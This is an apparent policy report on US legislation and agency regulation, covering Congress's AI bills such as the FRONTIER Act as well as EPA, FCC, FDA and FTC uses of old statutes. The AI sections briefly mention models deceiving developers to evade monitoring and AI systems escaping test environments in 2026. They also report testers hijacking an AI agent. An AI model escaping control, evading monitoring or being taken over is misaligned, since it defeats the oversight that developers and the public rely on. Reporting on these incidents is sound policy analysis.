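### Disputes over goals and disputes over means

Martín Vilató's findings are some evidence that polarized parties undo each other's work. The federal cases are a harder test of the full claim.

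| Case | Did the two sides share the goal? | Result | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning ban | Yes, on cloned babies | No law | No |
| Stem cell funding | Only in part | Two bipartisan bills, both vetoed | No |
| Genetic discrimination | Largely | Law after 13 years, still in force | Yes |
| Embryo riders | No | Renewed since 1996 and 2015 | No |
| Cap-and-trade | Mostly no | Near party-line House vote, no law | Partly |
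| Refrigerants | No, but both wanted the law | Law within three years, schedule intact in 2025 | Partly |
| Inflation Reduction Act | Mostly no | One-party law, partly repealed after three years | Yes |

The claim fits the genetic discrimination law and the Inflation Reduction Act well, but it fails for cloning, where members shared a goal and still passed nothing. It also fails for the embryo riders, which have survived several changes of party control even though the moral dispute behind them never ended.

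It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement is about goals or means. On the day the Senate passed the stem cell bill in 2006, it also voted 100 to 0 for a bill to promote stem cells obtained without destroying embryos. The dispute over the first bill was about means if the goal was to cure disease, but about the goal itself if it was to protect embryos. Anyone who classifies the cases after seeing the results can therefore make the claim look better supported than it is.

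Procedure partly explains why some of these laws were more durable than others. The Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits passed by simple majority, and Republicans could cut them the same way. The genetic discrimination and refrigerant laws are mainly regulatory, so repealing their central rules would normally take 60 Senate votes. They might have survived even if one party had passed them alone. Most of the Dodd-Frank Act survived, although it had passed almost entirely with one party's votes. Republicans wanted to undo much of it when they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017 and 2018, but they had to settle for a narrower rollback that 67 senators supported.

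The refrigerant law also shows that the parties can agree on a new law without sharing a goal, if each has its own reason to prefer it to the existing one. In the cloning dispute, each side preferred no law to the other's version. Mandatory gene synthesis screening is closer to the refrigerant case, because members of both parties see a security risk and the leading suppliers want their competitors to bear the same costs. If Congress made screening mandatory, repeal would probably require 60 Senate votes, whereas a future president could withdraw the November 2026 policy without Congress.

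## Congress on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence, unlike gene synthesis screening, does not lack attention in Congress. In 2024 House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who published 85 recommendations in a 253-page report, according to the news outlet NOTUS. By early December 2026 Congress had passed a law against fake intimate images and several AI provisions in defense bills, but no general law on how companies develop or test AI models.

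### What Congress has enacted

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Websites must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces this requirement. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the act in the Senate. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

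Like the internet laws that succeeded, the act addresses a narrow harm and gives companies a limited duty. Websites have to respond to specific complaints but don't have to predict what their systems might do. A related bill that would let victims sue the people who make or distribute fake images has moved more slowly. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but it had not advanced further as of June, according to a legislative tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026).

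Most other AI legislation has passed inside defense bills. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, was part of the defense bill that Congress enacted over Trump's veto after the 2020 election. The defense law of December 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies and sets up a Pentagon committee to study more advanced AI. These provisions bind investors and the government, and none requires a company to test a model before releasing it.

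### Two failed attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill used reconciliation, so it didn't need 60 Senate votes, but it had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that don't affect the federal budget. A ban on state laws has no obvious budget effect, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on broadband funding. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

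Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium, with even Cruz in favor.

The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its remaining supporters had little reason to defend it. But Democrats could not have defeated it alone. Republicans held 53 seats and needed only 50 votes plus the vice president's, so the moratorium failed because too many Republicans opposed it.

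In late 2025, Trump and House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans wanted any compromise to let states protect children and prevent fraud. The leaders left the ban out, and Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead.

### The draft of June 2026

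Both of these proposals would have displaced state law without putting much in its place. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine preemption with federal duties in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

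For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use one. States could still have restricted how employers use AI to choose job applicants, but California could no longer have required developers to publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Some advocates of AI safety rules liked the draft's federal duties but not its preemption of state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that this preemption would make it do more harm than good.

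### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. The bill focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

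The duties increase with the developer's size, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists them as follows.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
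| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

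The audit and the outside assessment check different things. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, but the test is too easy. The developer could pass the audit by running the test as promised, but the outside assessor would have to decide whether the test was good enough.

Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of the model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

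If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaking the reporting and audit rules. A separate bipartisan House bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

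State attorneys general could enforce the reporting, audit and assessment rules alongside the federal government. In a document on the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that shared enforcement keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The federal government was a single point of failure under the TikTok law.

### What the narrower bill left unresolved

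The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules for AI developers only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. The change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The preemption in the June draft would have ended after three years, but the Act's section-by-section summary gives no expiry date.

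Timing is a more immediate problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and gives large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. States could therefore lose their own rules before the federal ones applied. One expert, in reactions collected by Capitol Releases, suggests leaving state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

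The text also limits how well the law could keep up with technology, because the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to produce a model with the same dangerous abilities using a quarter of the computing, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, and its developer could escape every duty in the act unless Congress amended it. Other parts are easier to update. The department would review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year and would have to revoke an assessor's license if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete.

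The standard for adequate safety may be harder to apply than the threshold. Assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. They could therefore approve a model that poses a substantial risk of mass casualties if they expected enough good from it. Two competent assessors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because there is little data on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Although the bill requires assessors to be independent of the industry, the developer would choose which licensed assessor to hire and could favor a more lenient one.

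### From preemption to a federal floor

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that would let states go further. In November, Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to make it such a floor.

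Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy also announced a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, the act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also establish civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors have published only an outline and are still asking experts and committees for advice on the text.

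Preemption therefore doesn't divide the parties neatly. Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored a bill that preempts some state laws, while Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Accepting preemption may help a bill win votes. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

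### Chip controls in the defense bill

The AI legislation closest to passage in December 2026 concerns exports. In July members of Congress moved to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

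The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other American companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The government currently allows some sales of the previous generation, case by case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill and needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott backed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

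As of December 7, Congress had still not passed the final bill. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, was urging the Senate to act (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Senate Democrats had pressed Trump on AI export controls in September, when he met Chinese leader Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

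Like the TikTok law, the chip measures benefit from concern about China and from being part of a larger bill. But they would impose a large cost on an American company. If they pass, they will be evidence that Congress can act against a powerful domestic business when members of both parties see a threat to national security. They would still not regulate how American developers test their models.

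### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress, just under half the total, by their public statements and bills on AI. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party took the view more common in the other party. Democratic representative Seth Magaziner told Mathur that much of the earlier cooperation between the parties had "ground to a halt".

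Mathur acknowledges that the method was subjective. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but she moved them after she contacted members, whose staff complained that the label was too simple. The final figures therefore partly reflect how members want to appear. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, told Mathur that the industry's heavy election spending affects members. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

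Members' general views of AI also don't establish how they would vote on a particular bill. As a rough exercise, suppose all the critical members voted for a strict safety bill, all the positive ones voted against it, and the mixed ones split evenly. With 60 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans critical, and 15 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans positive, the bill would get votes from about 73 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans. That gap of about 50 points is wide, but much narrower than the gap on a party-line vote such as the one on the Inflation Reduction Act.

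Members of both parties also break with their colleagues. Republican senator Josh Hawley is a prominent critic of AI, and none of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation. The survey came before a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems got out of their developers' test environments. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited one of these incidents when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act in July.

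Voters seem less divided than their representatives on at least some AI questions. NOTUS reports that most Republicans and most Democrats oppose AI data centers in their own area. In a December 2026 survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 percent opposed them. Neither result shows whether voters would prefer federal or state audits, which is closer to what Congress is debating.

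### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, when they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. A bill that only blocks state AI laws will have little chance of a vote, while one that sets minimum federal standards should get a hearing more easily. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

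Democrats still can't pass a strict law alone. They will need 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has generally opposed strict AI regulation, although in June he signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models. He can veto reconciliation bills too. Democrats could attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill, but leaders might drop the rules if Senate Republicans threatened to block the package.

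Jones's study of earlier Congresses suggests that a party-line AI bill will face worse odds than before, because Republicans will hold a smaller share of Senate seats in January. A 50-point gap between the parties' votes, as in the rough exercise above, might be close to the limit Jones found when the president's party was well short of a majority.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

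### How the two models fare

Applying pivotal politics to AI requires counting state laws as part of existing policy, which becomes stricter as states pass more of them. This gives members of Congress who favor light regulation more reason to want preemption, and members who like the state laws a reason to block it. This account fits the fight over the June draft. But it doesn't explain the defeat of the 2025 moratorium as a result of polarization, because reconciliation had removed the filibuster and Republicans had enough votes to pass the moratorium without Democrats.

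Callander and Martin's 2016 model of policy decay predicts that a sudden failure makes a deal more likely. The summer's incidents seemed to increase interest in legislation. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September, though not necessarily quickly. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do anything about AI before the elections, except perhaps pass a weak measure on electricity costs. The incidents had not led to a safety law by early December.

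In their 2025 model, an opposition that expects to gain power may refuse a deal, which could explain the delay. Democrats had reason to wait if they expected to win in November, and existing state laws already suited many of them. But Republicans controlled both chambers and could have scheduled a vote on the FRONTIER Act themselves, so the lack of a House vote before the elections is poor evidence that Democrats obstructed it.

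The next Congress could provide a better test of the two models. If a safety bill wins a majority in both chambers but falls short of 60 votes in the Senate along party lines, that would support the pivotal politics model. A bipartisan law passed soon after another serious incident would support the decay model. If the leaders of the new majority never schedule a bill with sponsors from both parties, neither model will explain much, and the cause will look more like what stopped the 2022 privacy bill.

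## Federal agencies and presidential orders

Until Congress passes a general AI law, federal control of AI depends on what agencies and presidents can do with existing statutes. Using old statutes for new problems predates today's polarization. In December 1970 Richard Nixon used the Refuse Act of 1899, which banned dumping refuse in navigable waters without a permit, to start a permit program for industrial water pollution. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, using the Clean Air Act against climate change is a much less dramatic stretch. But Congress replaced Nixon's program with a new statute in 1972, and it has passed no such replacement for the Clean Air Act's use against climate change, which dates from 2007.

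### How an agency stretches a law

Freeman and Spence call the difficulty one of "fit". The words of an old statute may cover a new problem even though Congress designed its procedures for a different one. The agency first looks for a provision broad enough to apply and collects the evidence it requires. It then publishes a proposed rule and answers public comments, and for major rules the White House reviews the costs and benefits. Opponents usually sue, so judges decide whether the statute covers the new problem.

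A 1935 law, for example, requires wholesale electricity prices to be "just and reasonable". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which enforces it, has used those words to adapt the grid to wind power. Grid operators used to schedule electricity by the hour and could penalize wind farms that produced less than forecast. In 2012 FERC required schedules in 15-minute steps, which made the forecasts easier to meet. It also required operators to pay customers for cutting their use at certain times, at the same price power plants received for producing electricity. An appeals court struck down the payment rule in 2014, but the Supreme Court restored it in 2016.

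Agencies also hold back. FERC encouraged utilities to join regional grid organizations but never required it. The Fish and Wildlife Service declined to use the Endangered Species Act against greenhouse gases, because it would have had to link a particular oil well to the melting ice that polar bears depend on. Freeman and Spence argue that agencies are cautious even when Congress can't pass a law to overrule them. Committees can still hold hearings and threaten budgets, and agency lawyers appear before the same judges repeatedly.

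### Greenhouse gases

In 1999 environmental groups asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 it refused. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by 5 to 4, that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA therefore had to decide on scientific grounds whether they endanger public health or welfare. Congress neither created a program designed for greenhouse gases nor took away EPA's power to regulate them, though according to Freeman and Spence many people had expected it to do one or the other.

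EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009 and its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010. The car standards triggered another part of the Clean Air Act, which required permits for facilities that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Only large plants emit that much of most pollutants, but an apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide. EPA estimated that about 6 million facilities would need operating permits, compared with fewer than 15,000 before, so it set much higher thresholds for greenhouse gases. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not replace a number in the statute with its own. The Court still let EPA regulate greenhouse gases from facilities that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those facilities produced 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86 percent EPA had wanted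 to cover.

Existing power plants proved harder to regulate. The act lets EPA set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated". EPA had always based these limits on measures that made a plant itself run more cleanly. In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, it counted shifting production to cleaner plants as part of the system. A coal plant could comply by running less, investing in a wind farm, or buying credits from cleaner producers. EPA projected that coal's share of electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

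The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before any lower court had ruled on it, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The plan's target was a 32 percent cut in power plant emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. Emissions had already fallen 33 percent by 2019, according to the environmental group NRDC (2020). They were down 38 percent by 2020, when the pandemic also reduced demand for electricity (Environmental Integrity Project, *Power Plant CO2 Pollution Fell 38 Percent from 2005 to 2020*).

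Market forces were probably not the only cause of the early success, though Justice Elena Kagan attributed it to them alone. The Environmental Integrity Project credits cheap gas, wind and solar power, but also pollution rules that made coal plants more expensive to run. EPA (2019) likewise listed regulation and other policies alongside markets and technology. Utilities may also have closed some coal plants because they expected carbon limits eventually. Even so, the suspended rule can't have caused most of the fall in emissions. Companies met its target 11 years early without it, so the target would have required little extra effort from the industry as a whole.

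The legal dispute continued after the target had lost its practical importance. It ended with *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), in which six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Congress had not given EPA the power to base emissions limits on a shift between types of power plant. The Biden administration tried again in 2024 with a rule based on equipment at the plant itself. It required coal plants and some gas plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide.

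EPA repealed the endangerment finding for vehicles and all federal greenhouse gas standards for them in February 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists several reasons the agency gave, including that it lacks authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the final rule as relying only on the argument about authority. If the courts accept that argument, a future president could not restore the standards without a new statute. States, cities and nonprofits have sued, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

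On September 14, EPA also repealed most of the 2024 power plant rule and proposed to rescind every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power plants (EPA 2026). Environmental and health groups sued that week (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*), and 21 states sued two weeks later (Sorg 2026, *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*). EPA projects that the repeal will save $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the additional air pollution will cost about $780 billion, not counting the lost climate benefits, but that figure also covers the vehicle standards.

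Three administrations have written carbon rules for existing power plants, but none lasted until a plant had to comply. The vehicle standards took effect and lasted about 16 years, although their strictness changed with the president.

Giving up authority over greenhouse gases creates a difficulty for the administration in a separate case. Oil companies facing a climate lawsuit in Colorado argue that the Clean Air Act makes EPA, not state courts, responsible for these gases, and the Justice Department supports them. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) points out that this position conflicts with EPA's claim that the act gives it no such responsibility.

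### Two limits from the Supreme Court

*West Virginia* rests on the major questions doctrine. In extraordinary cases, where an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of a broad phrase. The Court was suspicious because EPA had found the power in a little-used section of a 1970 law and Congress had repeatedly rejected similar cap-and-trade programs.

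Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* explains that courts once used the doctrine mainly to decide how much weight to give an agency's interpretation of a law, but now use it to decide whether the agency can act at all. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that agencies cannot use "pen-and-phone regulations" as substitutes for laws. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that Congress writes broad provisions because it knows it can't foresee every problem.

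Gridlock therefore creates the need for an agency to act and can also count against the agency in court. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, had found nearly the opposite, that judges were more sympathetic to new readings of old laws in areas where Congress seemed unable to legislate.

The other limit affects ordinary disputes as well as extraordinary ones. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, if a statute was ambiguous, courts accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overturned this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may consider the agency's view.

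Agencies keep some discretion under *Loper Bright*. If Congress has expressly left a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" or "appropriate" standards, courts check that the agency stayed within that power. FERC's authority over electricity prices is therefore safer in court than an agency's claim that an old definition covers a new product.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband company should treat all internet traffic alike and not, for instance, slow down a video service that competes with its own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has tried to impose net neutrality under a 1934 law that Congress last overhauled in 1996. The law allows strict regulation of "telecommunications services", such as telephone lines, but not of "information services", and it doesn't make clear which category home broadband belongs to.

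| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The FCC bans blocking and unreasonable discrimination by home broadband companies |
| January 2014 | An appeals court strikes down most of the ban, because the FCC still classes broadband as an information service |
| 2015 | The FCC reclassifies broadband as a telecommunications service and adopts stricter rules, which a court upholds in 2016 |
| December 2017 | The FCC reverses the classification and repeals the rules, and a court upholds most of the repeal in 2019 |
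| April 2024 | The FCC restores the classification and the rules |
| January 2025 | An appeals court strikes them down, relying on *Loper Bright* |

The Federal Communications Commission voted 3 to 2 along party lines on net neutrality in 2015, 2017 and 2024. Both the 2015 rules and their repeal survived in court because *Chevron* allowed either reading of the statute. Broadband companies therefore had to follow different rules after each change of party control, although Congress had not amended the relevant definitions.

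The court that ended this cycle looked only for the best reading of the statute and concluded that broadband is an information service. A future FCC would probably need a new statute or a Supreme Court ruling to restore the federal rules, though some states have their own. *Loper Bright* can thus make policy more stable, because a court's reading of a statute survives a change of president. But that stability favors whichever side wins in court, and it makes the law harder to adapt if the technology changes again.

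### Biotechnology

In its Coordinated Framework of June 1986, the Reagan administration assumed that existing laws were mostly adequate for regulating genetic engineering and divided the work by product. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covered risks to plants, the EPA covered pesticides and some microbes, and the FDA covered food and drugs. A corn variety that makes its own insecticide, for example, has to satisfy all three agencies.

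The framework has lasted 40 years, with updates in 1992 and 2017, and no administration has tried to abolish it. Unlike the net neutrality rules, it never became a partisan dispute. Federal approval also helped companies sell unfamiliar products, and most of the work resembled what the agencies already did.

Existing laws still fit genetic engineering poorly in places. USDA based its authority on laws against plant pests. Early genetic engineers often used a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry new genes into a crop, so the crop came under those laws. When a company instead shot the genes into grass cells on tiny metal particles, USDA concluded in 2011 that it had no authority over the grass, although it had reviewed the same trait, resistance to weedkiller, in other crops. USDA issued a new rule in 2020 to modernize its approach, but a federal court threw the rule out in December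 2024 and the department returned to the old one.

Old laws can be too strict for a new product as well as too weak. The FDA, for example, regulates genetically engineered animals by treating their altered DNA as an animal drug. The company behind a fast-growing salmon first applied in 1995 and received approval in 2015.

Laboratory-developed tests are medical tests that a single laboratory designs and uses. They were mostly simple when Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, and the agency chose not to enforce its device rules against them. Many now use complex genetic analysis to guide cancer treatment. The FDA worried that inaccurate tests could lead patients to take the wrong drug or miss one they needed.

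A bipartisan bill, the VALID Act, would have created a separate system for such tests, with stricter review for riskier ones. Senators included it in a broader FDA bill in 2022, but Congress left it out of both the final version that September and the year-end spending law. The FDA then issued its own rule in May 2024, which would have phased in the device requirements over four years. The agency estimated that laboratories were offering about 80,000 such tests.

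A federal judge in Texas struck down the FDA's rule on March 31, 2025. The judge cited *Loper Bright* and held that laboratory testing is a professional service, not a device, noting that Congress had passed a separate law on laboratories in 1988. The government did not appeal. The FDA had claimed for decades that it could regulate these tests, but the case shows that a long-standing interpretation now gives an agency little protection if the agency hasn't used it.

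### The FTC's privacy orders

Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices in 1938, and the agency has turned that power into the nearest thing to a general federal privacy law. If a company breaks a promise in its privacy policy, the FTC can accuse it of deception. Most companies settle and accept an order that usually lasts 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for the first violation, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the order.

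Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. In July 2019 the FTC announced that the company would pay $5 billion for violating it. The FTC alleged that Facebook had, among other things, collected phone numbers as a security measure and then used them to target advertising without telling people. The FTC calculated that the penalty was almost 20 times the previous worldwide record for a privacy or data security case. A new order required independent board oversight of privacy and regular personal certifications by Mark Zuckerberg.

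Critics thought the penalty was too small. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2019) notes that Facebook reported strong quarterly earnings on the day of the announcement. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the settlement did little about the company's unjust gains. The $5 billion was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The penalty was also for breaking an earlier order, so a company with the same practices but no such order would not have faced it.

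For first violations, the FTC had instead asked courts to make companies repay customers or give up profits, under a provision that mentions only injunctions. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the provision does not allow such orders. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes this remedy as the agency's main way of obtaining money for first violations. The FTC can still seek repayment in some cases, but it often has to win an internal proceeding first. In July 2021 the House passed a bill to restore the remedy, but the Senate never voted on it.

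The FTC could in theory write general privacy rules instead of proceeding company by company. But in 1975 Congress gave it a slower rulemaking procedure than most agencies have, with extra notices and hearings. The agency started work on a privacy rule in August 2022 and had not formally proposed one when Joe Biden left office. Callander and Martin argue that legislators may want to keep agencies from repairing old laws on their own. That would fit this case, although Congress set the procedure long before polarization reached its present level.

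Agency orders against individual companies adapt well to new technology. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC could do this even though no statute mentioned facial recognition in stores. However, the ban applied only to Rite Aid.

### Whether agencies have a mandate

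Commentators as well as courts have criticized this use of old statutes. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) describes a common objection, that agencies use laws for purposes that neither the legislators who passed them nor their voters imagined, and that the present Congress has not approved. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, adds that such laws may reflect outdated knowledge and no longer have political support. Pierce (2020) extends the concern to presidents and cites Donald Trump's use of a 1962 trade law.

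An article in The Regulatory Review disputes the objection, because an agency that reinterprets an old law can respond to the people governed now. Freeman and Spence argue that leaving the old policy in place is not obviously more democratic than letting the agency adapt it. An earlier Congress made the agency responsible for the statute, and until the current Congress passes a new law, it has no better claim than the agency to interpret the old one. When Congress is gridlocked, inaction may also leave policy further from the political center than the agency's rule would.

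This reply is strongest when Congress deliberately used broad language and has since been silent. It is weaker for the Clean Power Plan, because Congress had considered cap-and-trade and declined to pass it. But Congress also failed to pass bills that would have taken away EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, so its inaction is ambiguous evidence of what it wants.

Some judges and scholars hope that blocking an agency will force Congress to decide. This has worked at least once. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco under its general power over drugs, and in 2009 Congress explicitly gave the agency power to regulate tobacco. But nine years is a long wait, and the result depends on Congress being able to act. After *West Virginia*, Democrats subsidized clean electricity through reconciliation, but Congress has not given EPA the authority that the Court said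 it lacked.

### Presidential orders on AI

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can place duties on private companies only if an existing statute gives the president that power, so presidents, like agencies, depend on laws that may not fit new technology.

In October 2023 Biden issued an order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the Commerce Department and share the results of their safety tests. The order didn't require any particular test or give the government power to stop a release. The department proposed a permanent rule for these reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

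The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created inside NIST, survived the revocation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and competitiveness.

The center's agreements can produce quick results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center's testers had found a way to take control of its ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. But the center cannot make a company submit a model or act on its findings. It works best with developers that already want outside testing, and those may not be the developers that need it most.

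Trump moved back toward oversight in 2026, first with the June order on voluntary reviews. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. A task force can coordinate agencies and recommend rules, but it can't create legal duties for developers. He had revoked one system of AI oversight and begun to build another within 18 months, without any change in the statutes.

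Presidents can also set conditions on federal money. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The DNA screening policy of November 2026 sets conditions on research funding. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also uses federal money as leverage. These conditions can influence a whole market if the government is a large enough customer, but a company that doesn't need the money can ignore them.

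### Export controls

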